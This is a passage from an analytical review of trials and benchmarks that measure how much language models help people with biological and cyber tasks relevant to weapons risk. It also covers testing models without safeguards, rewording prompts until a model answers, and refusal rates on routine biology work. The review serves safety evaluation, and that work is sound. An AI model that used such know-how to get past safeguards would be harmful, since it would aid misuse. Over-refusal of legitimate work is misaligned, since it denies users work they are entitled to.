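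OpenAI published its own trial in the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written research tasks, one for each stage of a possible attack. Specialists from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the marking guides. One of the firm's experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert confirmed the grades.

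Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Scores for completeness, which meant including the practical details each step requires, were 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI also found no saving in time.

The experts gained more from the model than the students did, but OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Their larger gain may have come from their training or from the lack of refusals, and this trial can't distinguish between them. OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in completeness is also ambiguous, because a model writes down every detail it produces, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not record it.

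Much of the public criticism concerned the statistics. The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more likely one is to look "significant" by luck. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers therefore often apply a correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison. OpenAI applied one, and according to Walsh, its results would have been significant without it.

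Scientists usually apply a statistical correction to avoid reporting effects that don't exist. In safety testing, missing a real effect may be worse. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish results both with and without the correction. They also say that a developer who claims a model gives no meaningful uplift should show that the effect lies within limits set in advance. A non-significant result does not show this, because a small trial will often produce one even when the model helps.

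Trials would have to be much larger to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without a model. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need about 75 people in each group to have that chance of detecting a rise to 25%, and about 700 to detect a rise to 10%. OpenAI's trial had 25 experts in each group. It compared average scores, which usually requires fewer people than comparing success rates, but OpenAI acknowledged that the trial could have detected only very large effects.

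### Novices with several models

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues gave novices much more time and a choice of models. Their trial, published in February 2026, covered eight sets of biology-related tasks and had two groups of participants.

The first group had ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and sociology, although two had studied computing. They spent two months on six sets of written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The second group had 47 people with a background in science or engineering who could program in Python. They did the coding tasks and a long virology design problem. Each person in this group worked either with models or without them, and typically did one task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the design problem. Every half hour, participants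 recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. If novices answer 5% of questions correctly without a model, that interval corresponds to 12% to 27% with one, so they would still get most answers wrong.

A single ratio also conceals large differences between tasks:

| Task set | Without models | With models | Plain ratio | Difference in points |
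|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| DNA design task in *ABC-Bench* | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

The ratios in the first three rows are fairly similar, but the gain in points is nearly three times as large for the DNA design task as for the virology test. Both groups scored zero on another *ABC-Bench* task, which the table omits. The models gave no measurable help there, but small improvements wouldn't show up on a task that nobody can do.

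On the long design problem, where every participant had the key paper from the start, people with models scored slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The instructions to participants mistakenly left out a requirement worth three of the ten marks in the last part, so Zhang and colleagues marked people on the other seven. This affects the comparison between people and models working alone more than the comparison between the two groups of people, who had the same instructions.

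### Whether the novices reached expert level

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. They led by 5.5 points on the virology test and by about 10 points on the human pathogen test. Experts scored higher on the test of routine molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

The novices had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time. The virology lead is also small. Two people attempted each of the 60 questions, so the novices' score is based on at most 120 answers and has a margin of error of at least eight points. The true margin is probably wider, because ten people supplied all the answers and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The trial provides good evidence that models brought novices into the same range as experts working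 quickly, but weaker evidence that the novices outperformed them.

A score also does not show whether a novice knows which answers to trust. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with models were right only about 45% of the time, and those without models about 35%. The models somewhat improved people's judgement of their own answers, but a novice who relied on every answer that felt certain would still be wrong more often than not, which could waste months in a long project.

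### Why people did worse than the models they used

Models working alone often did better than novices who had access to them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. A novice would have done much better on either test by copying a good model's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues measure synergy by dividing the joint score by the better of the two separate scores, which gives about 0.5 for the molecular biology test and 0.7 for LAB-Bench.

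One likely reason is that novices rejected correct answers from the models. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half said they were unsure which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking helps people who can recognise an error, but someone with no training in biology may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

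The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this shows the value of working back and forth with a model. The evidence is thin because only one person attempted each of the 18 questions. The researchers also stopped collecting data for this test early because a few participants had found questions from it posted online in full.

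A trial of beginners may understate the danger, because with practice a novice might learn to defer to the model on technical questions without learning any biology. But a novice who defers is only as accurate as the model, and on most of these tests even the best models left many questions unanswered or answered them incorrectly.

### How far the sample and the design can be trusted

Ten people produced all the results on the six written tests. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation that was a problem for RAND, and the gains on the two pathogen tests are too large to attribute to chance in which questions were sampled. It is less clear how well the results apply to other novices, since some participants already had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more from the models than a typical beginner would.

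The written-task group also alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern, not a random one. The trial would understate uplift if people learned biology from the models and used it later in the control condition, and overstate it if they put in less effort when they knew they had no model. Each person in the coding group worked in only one condition, so they couldn't carry over what they learned from a model to the control condition. But only about 15 people did each coding task, which made the results more sensitive to differences in ability. Averaging the two designs into one ratio summarizes the whole trial but doesn't estimate uplift for any particular kind of person.

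The researchers added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages. Letting participants switch between models is realistic, since attackers could do the same, but it means the uplift can't be attributed to one developer's product. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trial probably understates how much later ones would help.

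Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about safeguards needs more caution. They state that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty obtaining dual-use information, and Scale AI, where several of them worked, repeats this in its summary. The figure comes from an automated reading of participants' notes, in which 10.4% described a struggle with refusals. The other 89.6% did not mention one, which is different from reporting that it was easy. The tasks also differed from RAND's. A test question about a failed experiment looks much like ordinary science, while RAND's teams were asking for help with an attack.

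### Developers' trials with specialists

Developers can test a model before release and without its refusals, which outsiders usually can't do. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. They say this finding contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They also criticise previous uplift trials for having as few as eight to ten participants.

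In 2026, Anthropic reported two trials of Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a document describing the developer's tests. Participants wrote a virology protocol in the first trial and planned how to cause harm in a catastrophic biology scenario in the second. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second trial, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

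Another secondary account gives a total of 33 biologists with doctorates, who scored 0.64 on average with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone. That would be a ratio of 1.7, and a perfect score with a model would raise it only to 2.7. The account does not separate the two trials, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

The count of critical failures is more informative than the ratio. One critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol, so a person can earn over half the marks with a plan that would not work. A fall in the average number of failures can also matter even when nobody succeeds. If failures were spread at random, about one protocol in 700 would have none at an average of 6.6, and about one in 70 at an average of 4.3. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but a trial with a few dozen people would probably produce no complete protocol in either case. Finding no viable plans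 is therefore reassuring about the typical specialist, but it is weak evidence about the best one in a hundred.

The order of the three models may also reflect noise. People who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people who used the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, or its users may have been less skilled, since small groups often differ in skill by chance.

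Anthropic went further in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Volunteers in a trial can only approximate well-resourced threat actors, who would have colleagues, equipment and far more time.

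Walsh warned in 2024 that companies which pay for their own trials will face suspicion of a conflict of interest, while independent researchers may not get access to unreleased models. Vaccaro and colleagues add that companies use different tasks, marking criteria and reporting practices, so that nobody can line up the results to see a trend. They propose to fill the gaps between trials with a statistical model that predicts uplift from scores on cheaper tests:

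predicted uplift = β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights β from past trials, then run a new trial only when the prediction looked alarming. This could save a lot of time, since a human trial can take months and new models appear much faster. But the weights would come from a small number of trials that measured different things, and the models of most concern would have scores outside the range of the past data.

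### Why cyber testers mostly measure the model alone

Published cyber tests rarely include people who use the model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one that did, with 62 volunteers from inside the company, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then another of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither group completed significantly more stages of the attack with the model. Practice on the first challenge could have raised scores on the second, which would have made the model look more helpful than it was. But Llama 3 was a chatbot from 2024, so the result is very weak evidence about agents that can run commands and correct their own mistakes.

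Nothing practical prevents more trials of this kind. Hacking puzzles are harmless, students already compete at them, and a program can mark the result. Wages are not the main obstacle either. Zhang and colleagues paid their programmers $50 an hour, so a five-hour task cost up to $250 per person, not much more than the average of $204 that Lee and Brumley spent on each exploit attempt by Mythos Preview. But attempts by most models cost far less, and testers can run hundreds of them overnight without recruiting anyone.

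The main reason to leave people out of these trials is that an agent can carry out the whole task, with no physical work left for a person. If the agent can produce a working exploit, a novice may only need to start the agent. The model's score alone is then a reasonable estimate of what a novice could do with it, though it may be too high if novices interfere as they did in Zhang and colleagues' trial.

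This reasoning is much weaker when the agent fails, because a skilled hacker might finish an exploit that the agent left half done. A trial could test this by giving experienced security researchers the same unsolved tasks, with and without the model, and recording how many they complete and how long each takes. The results would also help estimate how much skilled groups, like the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign, gain from a model.

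## Trials in the laboratory

Unlike a written trial, a laboratory trial requires participants to carry out their plan. They have to operate unfamiliar machines, keep living cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. An error that a grader might miss on paper shows up as a dead culture or an empty tube. Participants can then try to work out what went wrong and start again, so these trials can also show whether a model helps people learn from failure.

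*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025.

### Choosing a harmless stand-in

Volunteers carry out a harmless procedure that requires skills similar to those needed to make a dangerous pathogen. This is possible because much laboratory work, such as growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and measuring tiny volumes of liquid, is similar whatever its purpose. Someone who can't do these things with harmless materials probably can't do them with dangerous ones. Success is weaker evidence that someone could make a pathogen, because the dangerous procedure may be harder. For example, Active Site notes that biologists generally consider the harmless virus in its trial simpler to build than influenza.

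*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States and lists five properties of a good stand-in task. First, the task must be safe even when a beginner makes a likely mistake. It should also be hard enough that few or no people can complete it without a model. It should resemble something a person in the threat model would need to do, with equipment such a person could plausibly have. It should be split into segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. Finally, where possible, the result should be measured by an instrument rather than judged by an observer.

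A very hard task that almost nobody completes without a model leaves plenty of room for improvement, but researchers learn little from the trial if almost nobody completes it with a model either. Scoring the segments separately helps, since some people will get further than others. The Los Alamos pilot was too easy by its own standard, while the Active Site trial was much harder than its designers intended.

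### How the largest trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. None had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques, though half were studying a biological subject. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and they received an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study.

The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three were the core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus. Together these represented the main skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the materials for one task did not carry over into the next. The fifth task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA molecule in a sample.

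For each task, participants received a goal but no procedure. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked. Safety officers watched them but gave no technical help.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had already taken a four-hour class on using language models. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Refusals should therefore have been much less of an obstacle than in RAND's trial of planning.

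Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using chatbots and from seeing AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post questions. Four of the 76 later admitted to occasionally using AI for study. Excluding them did not change any conclusions.

The assessors did not know which participants had used a model. Each participant had a secret code and an invented name such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers collected both groups' samples and shuffled them together before the assessors saw them.

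Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial, publicly recording its design and main outcome before it began. They registered their detailed analysis plan later, but before anyone revealed which results belonged to which group. So few people passed the warm-up at first that the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on to the other tasks. After the study, they also lowered the threshold for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided. Both changes applied equally to the two groups, and the second also came before the groups were revealed, so neither was likely to favour either group.

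The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Those developers had an interest in a reassuring result. Blind assessment and a main outcome fixed in advance are good protection against such influence, and Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

### What the novices achieved

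The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved this, as did five of the 76 without them.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
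| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

These figures count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect.

The best evidence that models help is for growing cells. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended regularly, with 79.7% succeeding with models and 62.5% without. People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests, which would leave about a 19% chance of at least one false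 positive if the tests were independent and the models had no effect. The success rate, time taken and number of attempts all favored models, which makes a real effect more likely than the p-value alone would suggest, although the three measures overlap.

Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into smaller steps, such as choosing the right materials. They tracked 22 steps, and more people reached each one with models than without, except for the last step of assembling DNA. In a separate analysis for each task, the probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%.

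The count of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it looks. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already reached the first four, so an early lead can persist through later steps without further help from the model. Starting a task also counted as a step, and people with models started tasks more often. That is useful to know, because a real project can fail when someone gives up before doing any practical work, but it does not show that the models helped at 21 separate points.

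The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in that range, and about an 86% chance that models help at all.

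Pooling makes good use of limited data, but the researchers added this analysis because completion rates were low, so it lacks the safeguard of being planned in advance. A typical ratio is also hard to interpret when the tasks differ so much in difficulty. On the warm-up, 78% of people succeeded without a model, so even a perfect model could not have produced a ratio above 1.3.

### Why so few completions left the answer open

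Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. They assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would complete all three core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. For individual tasks, they assumed that 58.5% would assemble DNA without a model and 42% would produce the virus. The actual rates were 18% and 12%.

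With so few completions, a few lucky or unlucky people can change the result. Five of the 76 people without models succeeded, so the other group would have needed 13 successes out of 77 to reach statistical significance, a rate about 2.6 times as high. A model that doubled the odds of success would have produced only nine or ten successes on average, so the trial would usually have missed the effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

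The trial does provide evidence against a large effect. The pooled estimate and the simple comparison of core completions happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62, which is well below the ratios of 4 and 5.4 that Zhang and colleagues found on written tests about pathogens. If models had raised completion rates by the same multiples in the laboratory, about a quarter to a third of the people using them would have completed the core tasks, instead of one in twenty.

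The trial rules out the expected differences in completion rates between people with and without models, but not the expected ratios. The difference in core completions was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 points. Specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) had expected 12% of people to succeed without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 points. The results exclude both gains, but not the corresponding ratios of about 2.1 and 2.3. The forecasters were clearly too optimistic about how many novices would finish, but they may have been right that models would roughly double the number.

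These numbers are still useful for judging risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold gain, if a future repeat of the trial found one, with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. After the forecasters saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together. The trial seems to have settled part of a disagreement that benchmark scores had not, though agreement among forecasters doesn't prove they are right.

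The success rates do not measure a novice's chance of building a virus alone. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one working project. However, they could not study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could spend much longer.

### Smaller studies that point to more help

The Los Alamos pilot, published in December 2025, had ten participants, all employees of the laboratory with no hands-on biology experience. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. They had about three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein, and an instrument checked whether the protein was there.

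Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the difference arose on the second day, when three of the five with the model completed the work and one of the remaining four without it did. The success rate was three times as high with the model, a larger ratio than any in the Active Site results, but with groups this small, a difference at least that favourable to the model would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

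After a second attempt, the total with the model was four of five. The paper gives the total without it as three of five, but describes only two successes. With either figure, the gap was no wider than after the first attempt.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December 2025, is more positive about how much models can help. It reported that models had overtaken doctoral-level scientists at troubleshooting, and that models with search and coding tools could increasingly design workable experiments and DNA constructs. Hong and colleagues cite the report among hands-on laboratory studies, which they say are rare and are very small, short or both.

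These findings may conflict less with the larger trial than they appear to, because the tasks were very different. At Los Alamos, the researchers supplied all the materials for one three-day procedure. The Active Site participants had to choose their own materials, and they had to master three different procedures to count as a success on the main measure. A model that is good at explaining a standard procedure step by step would help more with a task like the one at Los Alamos.

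Support for participants differed as well. When Los Alamos participants got stuck, an expert helped them briefly, sometimes by working with them on another prompt. The authors rightly warn that the success rates therefore don't represent what people could do alone. The expert's help could have hidden the model's contribution by getting people without the model past their difficulties, or increased it by showing people with the model how to ask better questions. Ten participants are too few to tell which effect was larger.

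The choice of measure may explain even more. The Los Alamos figures of three and one are for first attempts, while the Active Site participants could keep trying for eight weeks. If help lets people succeed sooner, an early test can show a large benefit, and a later test can show none because the people without help have caught up. The Active Site results on growing cells partly fit this pattern, because models saved people time and attempts, though some difference in final success remained.

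AISI's findings on design are about planning experiments. A workable design removes one obstacle, but a novice still has to carry it out, so models could get much better at design without a similar rise in the number of novices who complete experiments.

The Los Alamos researchers go further and argue that uplift studies should aim to describe in detail how people use a model, because people vary too much for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. By watching participants closely, they found that an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could respond to video and speech, often told people to press a red button on machines that had none. Participants considered the later version's text answers more reliable, but so long that reading them slowed the work down. Still, only a comparison with enough people can show whether a model's good advice outweighs its errors. Researchers can collect both kinds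 of evidence, as the Active Site trial did.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Models may have produced modest laboratory results because they know the science but can't pass on tacit knowledge, though the evidence for this is mixed. Participants in both Active Site groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Two in five people with access to models never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who uploaded more photographs or used the models more heavily were no more successful at growing cells.

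The models also frequently gave participants incorrect advice, according to an analysis of their conversations by SecureBio and RAND (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier.

The trial's own data also support this, especially for assembling DNA, the only task on which people with models had a lower success rate. Hong and colleagues report that the models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the others, but took about as long to request the correct ones. The models were more useful for growing cells, where participants mostly needed clear instructions for a common procedure.

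This changes what the trial implies about later models. Better answers would make little difference if participants failed only because they lacked manual skill, but if bad advice caused much of the failure, a more accurate model could raise success rates even among equally unskilled users. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025, when one model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and 2026, when another recommended the right ones. But participants need more than correct advice, and nobody in the trial had access to the newer model.

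Frequent errors are consistent with claims that models had already beaten expert virologists on written tests. A model can beat the experts on a difficult test and still get most of it wrong, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' study did on the human pathogen test. A novice may spend a week acting on a bad answer, where a specialist might recognise the error and ask again.

Hong and colleagues suggest that test scores may overestimate how much models help novices, partly because experts write the questions. The participants may also not have learned to use the models well, in which case the trial underestimates what a more practised novice could do.

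Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so a general loss of morale doesn't explain the difference. This is a reason not to rely on users' impressions of a model's advice before they have tested it.

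### The cost and delay of another trial

METR estimates that the Active Site trial, which one of its researchers helped to lead, cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It estimates that two question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Test-makers can reuse a question set on every new model, but METR points out that models now outscore experts on most new sets within months, after which the tests can no longer rule out danger. The yearly costs of trials and question sets are therefore closer than they look.

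Time and skilled staff are harder to find than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial. They had to design and try out the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit 153 people before the eight weeks of laboratory work could begin. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and when the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session, they covered an earlier generation of models.

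METR proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests still predict laboratory results. Developers would still use the quick tests for each release. If a trial showed a greater danger than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it still controlled. As METR acknowledges, this would not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. It would also be a poor arrangement if a single misuse in the months between trials could be catastrophic.

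Repeating the trial should be cheaper than running the first one. METR says most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model for existing participants to use is straightforward. That is true of the practical arrangements, but comparing several models separately would mean dividing the participants into smaller groups, and the first trial already had too few successes. A repeat of the same size would usually detect a large change. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter. If success without a model stayed near 6.6%, a gain of that size would be statistically significant about four times in five.

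No published randomised trial has measured how much models released in 2026 help novices in a laboratory. The Active Site participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the later weeks, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older model than either. The 2025 results become less reassuring as newer models give better advice.

No published laboratory trial has compared trained biologists with and without a model, either. Scientists have reported successful projects in which trained researchers used AI systems, but without a control group those reports can't show how much the AI contributed. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, and when a trial tests help with new designs, researchers have no established procedure to mark the results against. Research closer to real weapons also needs stricter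 oversight. METR recommends starting pilot studies now. Experts could begin with the same harmless tasks that the novices attempted. Many would finish them easily without a model, so researchers would need to measure time and errors or make the tasks harder.

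## Getting a model's full ability to show in a test

A language model may score low on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them, or because it refused to answer, ran out of computing budget or worked with poor tools. An attacker might avoid the last three problems, so even many failures don't prove that the model can't do a task. Testers who want to treat a low score as a sign of safety therefore have to work at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability.

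*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives some older examples of tests that understated a model's ability. Meta had used its own cyber tests to rule out dangerous abilities in a model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The essay accepts Meta's conclusion that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's results didn't support it. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one Claude model and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, and the difference between its score and Anthropic's was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

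### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Suppose a model takes a 100-question quiz on wild mushrooms. It could answer 80 of the questions correctly, but it refuses 50 because its developer was worried about poisonings. If the refusals are unrelated to which questions it could answer, it gives 40 correct answers. Counting refusals as errors produces a score of 40%, which reflects the model's refusals as much as its knowledge, while scoring only the 50 questions it answered gives the correct figure of 80%.

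Leaving refusals out works only if the refused questions are typical of the rest. In the two extreme cases, it gives the wrong answer too:

| The 50 refused questions | Correct answers | Refusals counted as errors | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical mixture | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| All 20 that the model doesn't know, and 30 that it does | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| Only questions that the model knows | 30 | 30% | 60% |

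SecureBio reports that an unreleased model scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, more than any of the human experts who had taken it, and refused no questions. Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered but refused over half of them, so the figures don't show which model knows more molecular biology.

Researchers have not settled on one rule for scoring refusals. Zhang and colleagues counted them as zero when they tested models alone on their long virology problem, so they may have understated what those models could do. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how agents handle routine and dangerous biology tasks, leaves refused runs out of its success rate. Even a low refusal rate can affect a comparison between models. On World-Class Biology, Reflection AI's Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and leaving those refusals out raised its score from 37.9% to 39.8% and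 its rank from eighth to sixth of 13.

The sensible solution is to publish both scores along with the refusal rate, because refusal rates vary widely between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, which refused from under 10% to almost 100% of questions on dangerous biology. Counting refusals as errors on questions like these would mostly rank the models by how often they refuse.

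### Why testers ask for a model without its safeguards

Developers sometimes give testers a version of a model that has had little or no training to refuse, and switch off the separate filters that block dangerous requests. The test result should then still hold if an attacker gets around the safeguards or steals the model, or if the developer loosens the safeguards later. For a model that anyone can download, the version without safeguards is also the realistic one to test, because users can retrain the model.

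When a provider's filter blocks many requests, outside testers with ordinary accounts learn how strict the filter is but very little about the model. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a company blog post about *BioSecBench-Refusal*, reports that one set-up with GPT-5.5 produced refusals on 60% of routine biology tasks. In two-thirds of those cases, the provider's filter blocked the request before the model could answer or refuse. LatchBio calls some of its estimates preliminary because the filter left so few of the model's own responses to study.

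Testers can reword questions until the model answers, but this takes time they rarely have before a release, and a reworded question may be easier or harder than the original. Tests with the safeguards on are still worth running because they show what an ordinary customer can get, but they can't support a claim that the model lacks the knowledge.

### How much the computing budget matters

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports the most detailed published experiment on the effect of computing budgets. The researchers let models use far more tokens than usual and make repeated submissions, and summarised old work when a model's working memory filled up. In the cyber part, ten models attempted 71 hacking puzzles five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, so their scores are lower bounds. However, a model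 counted as still improving if it gained as little as one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. The runs were still inexpensive, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

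Harder tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most for judging danger.

Scores from tests with a low token limit can also lead officials to underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI put the 80% time horizon of the best models at roughly two hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours, though this figure is partly an extrapolation because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

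A larger computing budget doesn't help on every task. In the same set of experiments, a tenfold increase added about 12 points on very hard mathematics problems, while a much larger increase added less than half a point on medical conversations. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) finds a similar contrast within computer security. It calculates what the score on finished runs would have been if the tester had stopped each one earlier. Larger budgets raised success on the hacking puzzles in Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on a set of defensive investigations. Agents seem to gain most where they can check their own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. If so, budgets may matter less for written biology questions than for cyber tasks, though the published experiments don't test this directly.

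Irregular, a company that tests AI security, suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success:

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

In an invented example, a model tries to solve jigsaw puzzles from photographs. With a $1 budget per attempt it succeeds 1% of the time, so each success costs $100. With $5 it succeeds 20% of the time, at $25 per success, and with $20 it succeeds 25% of the time, at $80 per success. The $5 budget has the lowest cost per success, so a criminal who cared about money might choose it. A tester who stopped there would miss the puzzles that the model can solve only with $20. AISI is working on a stricter rule for safety testing, under which testers keep raising the budget until an increase no longer lets the model complete harder tasks.

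### How much the surrounding software matters

The software that runs an agent can change its cost as well as its score. GPT-5.5 did better on Lee and Brumley's browser flaws when their software prompted it to keep going. It did almost as well in OpenAI's own agent program, where it gained some control over the browser's memory on 20 of the 41 flaws. An attempt in that program cost $10 on average, compared with $51 in Lee and Brumley's software without the prompts to keep going.

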